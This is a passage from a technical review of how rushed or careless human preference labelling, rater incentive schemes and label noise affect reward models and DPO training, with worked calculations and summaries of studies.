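Converting the scores into a pass-or-fail bonus can undo the guarantee. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, explain that most such proofs show only that honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough only if each extra point is worth the same to the rater. With a pass-or-fail bonus, extra points matter only near the threshold. They propose a scheme for two-option questions that favours honesty under any reward that rises with the score. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, point out that people form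 graded impressions but must reduce them to one of two answers. When they added this step to well-known schemes, most of the honest equilibria disappeared. Raters face the same problem when they feel a response is "slightly better" but have to pick a winner.

### Did workers understand the scoring?

In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested more than a dozen social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk workers who answered questions about a website's content. The two most effective incentives, the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. The real gains may be somewhat smaller, because the best results among so many incentives are usually partly due to luck.

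The workers probably didn't respond to the serum's mathematics. Lehmann classifies this experiment, like most tests of the serum, as a test of the "intimidation method", in which researchers tell people that honest answers will earn them the most but don't explain the scoring. The penalty for disagreement has the same theoretical flaw as pay for matching, yet it worked about as well as the serum. Both schemes told workers that someone would compare their answers with other people's, which alone may have made them more careful. The questions also had right answers, so workers who tried to guess the majority answer had a reason to look for the correct one.

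Other experiments show that just telling people honesty pays can have a large effect. In one by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. When the researchers told a third group that honesty would pay, the figure was 47%. But Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found no difference in answers to ordinary survey questions about health and well-being.

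There is less evidence for the scoring itself. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They received no explanation of the scoring but saw their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the experiment went on. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the scores encouraged honesty. He also cites two studies, one of students grading one another's work and one of online workers, in which a related scheme slightly improved the data. The researchers checked comprehension, but Lehmann doubts that participants understood the scheme itself.

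A vendor could easily give raters the same reassurance by telling them that careful labels earn the most. But the claim may be false, since in theory it holds only if other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions are met. In at least one study that Lehmann cites, honest people did not earn the most on average. A participant in a ten-minute survey is unlikely to find this out, but raters who spend months on a platform can compare their pay.

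### Asking the same rater twice

A vendor can instead reward self-consistency, using hidden repeats to measure it. Liu and colleagues calculate the chance of a repeated label from the commitment level η and a number δ (delta), which measures how unstable a careful rater's choices are. When raters pay attention, they repeat their label with probability 1 − δ/2. When they guess, they repeat it half the time. Together, this gives

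P(same label) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater gives the same label on 95% of repeated comparisons, and a rater with η = 0.8 does so on 86%. If the vendor accepts a 10% risk of wrongly flagging the first rater and a 10% risk of missing the second, it needs fewer than 100 repeated comparisons to distinguish them. At 12 minutes per comparison, 80 repeated comparisons take 16 hours.

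The formula assumes that a rater who was careful the first time is also careful the second time. If attention varies independently between the two occasions, η² replaces η and the less careful rater repeats only 79% of labels, which would make the test easier.

Expert checking needs far more labels. According to Liu and colleagues, a rater agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cη) / 2, where c measures how closely careful raters' preferences match the expert's. If careful raters and the expert would each pick the more popular response 77% of the time, c is about 0.3. The fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and the rater with η = 0.8 agrees 62% of the time. The vendor would need about 1,700 checks to tell them apart with the same error rates.

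That is well above the 100 to 500 checks that Liu and colleagues estimated for most of their datasets. Their estimate is for an ideal checker who knows what share of people would prefer each response and can give more weight to clear-cut comparisons, whereas a real expert adds only one more opinion on each pair.

### How stable is a careful rater?

The advantage of self-consistency depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues argue that it should be, because careful people ought to have fairly stable preferences, but the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives reason for doubt. Its participants could not see their earlier answers, and about a quarter of even their "much better" choices changed:

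| First answer | Same response preferred again | δ if the raters were fully careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.52 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.83 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.64 |

With δ = 0.64, the fully careful rater gives the same label again 68% of the time, and the rater with η = 0.8 does so 64% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 1,100 repeat labels, or 220 hours at 12 minutes each. The test is then only slightly better than expert checking at c = 0.3.

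However, the raters may not have been fully careful. A rater with δ = 0.1 who paid attention to only 40% of the comparisons would also repeat 68% of labels. The repeat rate gives only the product η × (1 − δ), here 0.36, so it can't separate carelessness from changing preferences. A vendor would have to measure δ first, for example by giving the same repeated comparisons to raters with generous hourly pay and no time limit.

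δ may also be lower in ordinary preference labelling. The participants judged personalised answers to their own questions, and three days can change what a person wants from an answer, as in the paper's example of a presentation due the next day. They could also answer "about the same", and the researchers counted a switch to that answer as a change, although a rater who had to pick a winner might have kept the original choice. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 57% to 79% for the overall repeat rate. In the multilingual project PARIKSHA, repeated labels matched more than 90% of the time, which puts δ below 0.2 if the raters were fully careful.

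A vendor can reduce δ by repeating only comparisons that the rater rated "much better" the first time. But some of these will be so clear that even a rater who skims gives the same label twice, and striking pairs are also easier to remember.

### How raters can beat the scores

Memory can make a careless rater look consistent. A rater who guesses on every comparison but remembers and repeats 72% of the earlier labels would give the same label on 86% of repeats, matching the rater with η = 0.8 in the example. A bonus for consistency would also give raters a reason to keep notes on their earlier labels. Waiting longer before repeating a comparison makes it harder to remember but gives real preferences more time to change.

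Surface heuristics are an even bigger problem. With δ = 0.1, a rater who always picks the longer response would score 100% for consistency, and a careful rater would score 95%. A consistency bonus would therefore favour the first rater unless the vendor also used golden questions in which the shorter response is better.

A common improvement on pay for matching subtracts how often two raters' choices match on different comparisons from how often they match on the same one, so raters who always click the left-hand response earn nothing. But like kappa, this method doesn't correct for a shared preference for length. If the platform randomises the sides, two raters who always choose the longer response score 100 − 50 = 50 points, while the two careful raters in the earlier example, with 80% accuracy, score 68 − 50 = 18.

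Raters who copy from the same chatbot benefit in the same way. To prevent this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have the buyer ask a chatbot for its own labels. The buyer then scores raters by comparing agreement on one task with agreement on another task that the chatbot labelled the same way. Raters who copy earn roughly nothing if the buyer's chatbot gives much the same answers as the one they copied from. The same method could remove the reward for choosing responses by length. If the vendor compares only pairs in which the longer response is on the same side, raters who choose by length score 0 and the careful raters in the example score 15.

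Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five kinds of language model. When the buyer used the same model as the cheating workers, the human labels still shared more information with one another than the chatbot labels did. In simulations, their method found workers who guessed or copied on some tasks more reliably than the other methods they compared. It can't reliably catch people who do the work and then decide when to substitute the chatbot's answer. It also doesn't stop raters from agreeing on labels in a group chat, because the buyer has no copy of what they agreed.

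Any payment for agreement can also penalise people with unusual tastes. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer short ones, and each match with another rater pays $1. An honest rater in the majority then earns 80 cents per comparison on average, and one in the minority earns 20 cents. Raters in the minority could start imitating the majority or leave, and either would make the labels look more unanimous than people's preferences are. Rewarding self-consistency treats the two groups equally if their preferences are equally firm, but it would still penalise a careful rater who finds many pairs nearly equal. A vendor should therefore compare raters on similar mixtures of clear and close pairs.

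## What careless labels do to the trained model

Careless labels damage the trained model much less when raters guess than when they rely on the same shortcut. Researchers can calculate the difference using the commitment level η, the share of comparisons that raters judge with care.

### Guesses and shortcuts compared

In the coin-flip model, a response that careful raters prefer with probability *p* receives η × *p* + (1 − η) / 2 of the labels, so its lead over an even split is η × (*p* − 0.5). Carelessness shrinks the lead but never reverses it, so the better response still wins, given enough labels. With *n* labels, chance typically moves the observed share by about 0.5 / √*n*. For the lead to be *z* times that size, the developer needs

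*n* = *z*² / (4 × η² × (*p* − 0.5)²)

The number of labels needed grows as 1/η², so halving η means buying four times as many. If *p* is 70% and *z* is 2, the developer needs 25 labels when they are fully careful (η = 1) and 100 when η = 0.5. These labels can be spread across many similar pairs, because a reward model combines evidence from all of them.

Now suppose careful raters prefer the shorter response, but every careless label goes to the longer one. The shorter response then receives only η × *p* of the labels. With *p* = 0.7 and η = 0.6, it wins 62% of the labels under coin flips but 42% under the length shortcut. A majority vote reduces the first kind of error and makes the second worse:

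| Labels on the comparison | Majority wrong, coin flips | Majority wrong, length shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 58% |
| 5 | 28% | 65% |
| 25 | 11% | 79% |

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of image labelling, proves that adding two voters to an odd-sized panel makes a wrong majority less likely only if each voter is wrong less than half the time.

If careless raters always pick the longer response, they reverse a majority preference for the shorter one whenever η, the share of labels from careful raters, falls below 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the share of careful raters who prefer the shorter response. That threshold is 0.71 when *p* = 0.7 and 0.91 when *p* = 0.55, so close comparisons reverse first as η falls. Always picking the longer response is an extreme case, though. With *p* = 0.7 and η = 0.6, careless raters would have to pick it more than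 80% of the time to change the winner.

If every label were careful, a Bradley-Terry reward model would score the shorter response 0.85 points above the longer one. If careless raters chose at random, the gap would shrink to 0.49 points. If they picked the longer response instead, it would score 0.32 points above the shorter one. In that second case, reinforcement learning would push the assistant towards longer responses that careful readers like less.

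### Many quick labels or fewer careful ones

Suppose a company spends $12,000 on raters at $20 an hour, which buys 600 hours. As in the earlier worked example, η = 1 − e^(−*t*/3) when a rater takes *t* minutes on a comparison. If careless labels are coin flips, *N* labels are as informative as η²*N* fully careful ones. The last column applies if careless raters choose the longer response and 70% of careful raters prefer the shorter one.

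| Minutes per comparison | Labels | η | Equivalent careful labels | Share for the shorter response, length shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 72,000 | 0.15 | 1,700 | 11% |
| 2 | 18,000 | 0.49 | 4,260 | 34% |
| 4 | 9,000 | 0.74 | 4,880 | 52% |
| 6 | 6,000 | 0.86 | 4,490 | 61% |
| 12 | 3,000 | 0.98 | 2,890 | 69% |

If careless raters guess, the best pace is just under four minutes. Checking everything for 12 minutes wastes money, and so does clicking through in 30 seconds. In general, the faster of two paces wins if

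η at the fast pace / η at the slow pace > √(fast time / slow time)

Cutting the time per label from six minutes to two triples the number of labels, so for the faster pace to do as well, its η must be at least 58% of η at the slower pace. In this example it is 56%, so the slower pace is slightly better.

With the length shortcut, 18,000 two-minute labels would make the company more certain of the wrong answer. At four minutes per label, the right response barely wins. Its lead is clearest, relative to chance, at about ten minutes per label.

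Careful labelling is also more worthwhile when comparisons have costs other than reading time. If prompts and checking add $1 per comparison, the best time to spend on each one rises to almost six minutes, assuming careless labels are coin flips. A company that pays raters per comparison also saves nothing when they rush.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained models on labels with known error rates. A small language model wrote pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies, and a larger model, which they had trained on human preferences, judged which response in each pair was better. They treated these judgments as correct, made up to 50% of the labels disagree with them, and trained the small model on the labels with DPO. They then counted how often the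 larger model preferred the small model's new responses to its old ones.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Once more than 40% were wrong, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and did harm only at 50%.

The 1/η² rule helps explain the steepening. If careful labels are always right and careless ones are coin flips, an error rate ε corresponds to η = 1 − 2ε. When the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, η falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the developer needs 1.8 times as many labels. When it rises from 30% to 40%, η falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the developer needs four times as many.

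Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error: random flips, errors that were more likely on close pairs, and errors from adding random amounts to each response's score. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to biases that labellers share. The study's judge was also correct by definition, and no developer has such a judge.

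Later studies also found that models tolerate a fair amount of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that larger reward models kept improving in much the same way when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The paper suggests that larger samples are needed for the errors to average out.

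Tolerance for wrong labels depends on how distinct the good and bad examples are. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama models on statements about AI behaviour and flipped up to half of the labels. Accuracy held up longer when a model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart. It held up under more errors in an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters than in an untuned one of the same size, and under the fewest in a 3-billion-parameter model. In their theory, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of wrong labels. If the errors come from labelling by coin flip, this equals 1/η², where η is the share of labels not chosen that way. The statements were much simpler than pairs of long responses, so the error rates at which accuracy fell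 may not apply to such pairs.

### Do artificial flips resemble hurried people?

Researchers usually simulate careless raters by reversing the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a standard protocol. This imitates raters who click without reading, but not skimmers, who still get most obvious comparisons right. Random flips also leave out shortcuts that many raters share, so they probably understate the harm that time pressure can do.

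Real disagreement between labellers depends on both the item and the person. In a professional image-labelling project with almost 200,000 tasks, Liao and colleagues found that ambiguous images, differences between workers and fatigue within a shift all predicted disagreement with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people judging harmful content ranged gradually from more to less consistent, with no clear split between good and bad raters, so a developer can't expect to fix the data by dismissing a few careless people.

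One experiment suggests that the difference between artificial and real labelling errors sometimes matters little. *LARP* (2025) tested data filtering with each kind of error and found similar results. The real errors came from Mechanical Turk workers, who had mislabelled about 17% of a set of images. This finding may not apply to preference labels, because the images had right answers and labelling them has no obvious shortcut like choosing the longer response.

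Estimates of how many preference labels are wrong don't show how many were careless. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, while Im and Li cite an estimate of 25–30% for the same data. Guessing between two responses gives the wrong label about half the time, so if careful labels were always right, a 39% error rate would mean that raters had guessed on 78% of the comparisons. Much of the supposed error more likely comes from differences in taste or mistakes by the models used to make the estimate.

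In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) added label errors that depended on the content of each pair. They scored each pair on the responses' length, how predictable the text was, and how strongly a model preferred one response, then flipped the label of every pair that scored above a cutoff. The errors therefore fell on the same kinds of pair each time and could not average out. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO picked the better response 68% of the time with no added errors, 59% with 20% of labels flipped and 52% with 40% flipped.

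The effect on the model's own writing was less consistent. Its win rate against the starting model fell only from 67% to 64% on UltraFeedback, but from 87% to 27% on a second dataset. The experiment doesn't simulate a preference for long responses, because the rule used the average length and the size of the length gap, not which response was longer.

### Training methods that expect errors

Some training methods build the error rate into the penalty for a wrong prediction. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as possibly wrong:

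penalty = (1 − ε) × penalty for the label + ε × penalty for the opposite label

This stops the model from becoming too confident but also weakens correct labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a version called rDPO that removes this distortion on average:

penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the label − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

In the first section's example, a model that gave response A a 73% chance received a penalty of 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. With ε = 0.2, rDPO changes these penalties to −0.02 and 1.65. If the correct label is A, the model is given the label A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so its average penalty is 0.31, the same as with error-free labels.

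The correction doesn't recover the lost information. For a simplified class of language models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the remaining error is at most proportional to 1 / ((1 − 2ε) × √*n*). To keep that limit constant when some labels are coin flips, a developer still needs 1/η² times as many labels. The method also assumes that every label has the same known chance of being wrong.

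Neither method worked well when the errors depended on content. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on UltraFeedback was 54% with cDPO, 48% with rDPO and 71% with their own method, FA-DPO. FA-DPO estimates the chance of error for each comparison from features of the pair, and trains against the given label when that chance is above one half. The test favoured FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues used the same kind of formula to create the errors and to detect them, although they gave the detector only the length features.

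When raters share a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, no loss function can distinguish it from a real preference using the labels alone. Suppose the shorter response gets 42% of the labels. Perhaps 70% of careful raters preferred it and the other raters just picked the longer one, or perhaps everyone read carefully and only 42% preferred it. A developer needs outside evidence to tell these cases apart, such as a sample of labels from raters with plenty of time.

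Robust training can also reduce performance when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested its method at several strengths on a task involving health workers' priorities. The most cautious setting scored higher than ordinary DPO when label errors were frequent (499 to 400), but lower when the researchers added none (781 to 877). Milder settings did better than DPO in both cases.

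### Removing doubtful labels

Gao and colleagues also tried discarding pairs of responses that were close in quality before training. This helped when labeling errors were concentrated in close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data, but an extremely strict cutoff left too little to train on. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because clear pairs were just as likely to be mislabeled. The filter used the same judge that defined the right answers, so a developer's filter would work less well.

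In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. The most consistent method removed a pair if most of six reward models disagreed with its label. They also varied how many pairs two other methods removed, and removing 20–30% generally worked best.

These gains don't all come from catching careless raters. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, that even a careful rater would have struggled with. Reversing a label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and it makes a correct label wrong.

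By contrast, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised its best reward model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. The project had checked its data against a reward model trained on human-verified labels, which probably helped it tell wrong labels from bad prompts. Before this curation, adding 12 million pairs had brought almost no improvement.

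Filtering can make a shared bias worse. If 58% of labels favour the longer response because annotators used length as a shortcut, a filter that removes minority labels will discard the correct 42%. A committee of reward models could also discard correct labels if they had all learned to favour length from earlier human labels.

### From working conditions to the trained model

No public study appears to follow a change in rater pay or time limits through to a trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers whether changes in a rater's state distort labels and whether the distortion survives training, but it proposes a way to audit for this and does not measure the effect. Liu and colleagues cite the noise experiments as evidence that label quality matters, but say its exact relationship to the finished assistant's performance is unclear.

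The closest experiment is in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which varied the information and tools that raters had. The same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons, and the researchers added each set to the training of a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What raters had | Gain in average score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
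| Also search engines, AI tools and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of one another before the experiment, so the first gain could be chance, but the third is too large to dismiss as chance. The strict procedure required raters to search the web when a task needed fact-checking, and a short time limit would leave them little time to do so. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of the tools from the benefit of any extra time raters spent.

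A developer could extend the randomised test of time limits suggested earlier by training a reward model on each group's labels. It would need to compare the models once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal spending, because raters given five minutes per comparison could produce up to three times as many labels for the same money as raters given 15. If the model trained on the five-minute group's labels still did worse with three times as many labels, particularly on comparisons where careful raters prefer the shorter response, a shared shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, would be a more likely cause than random guessing.
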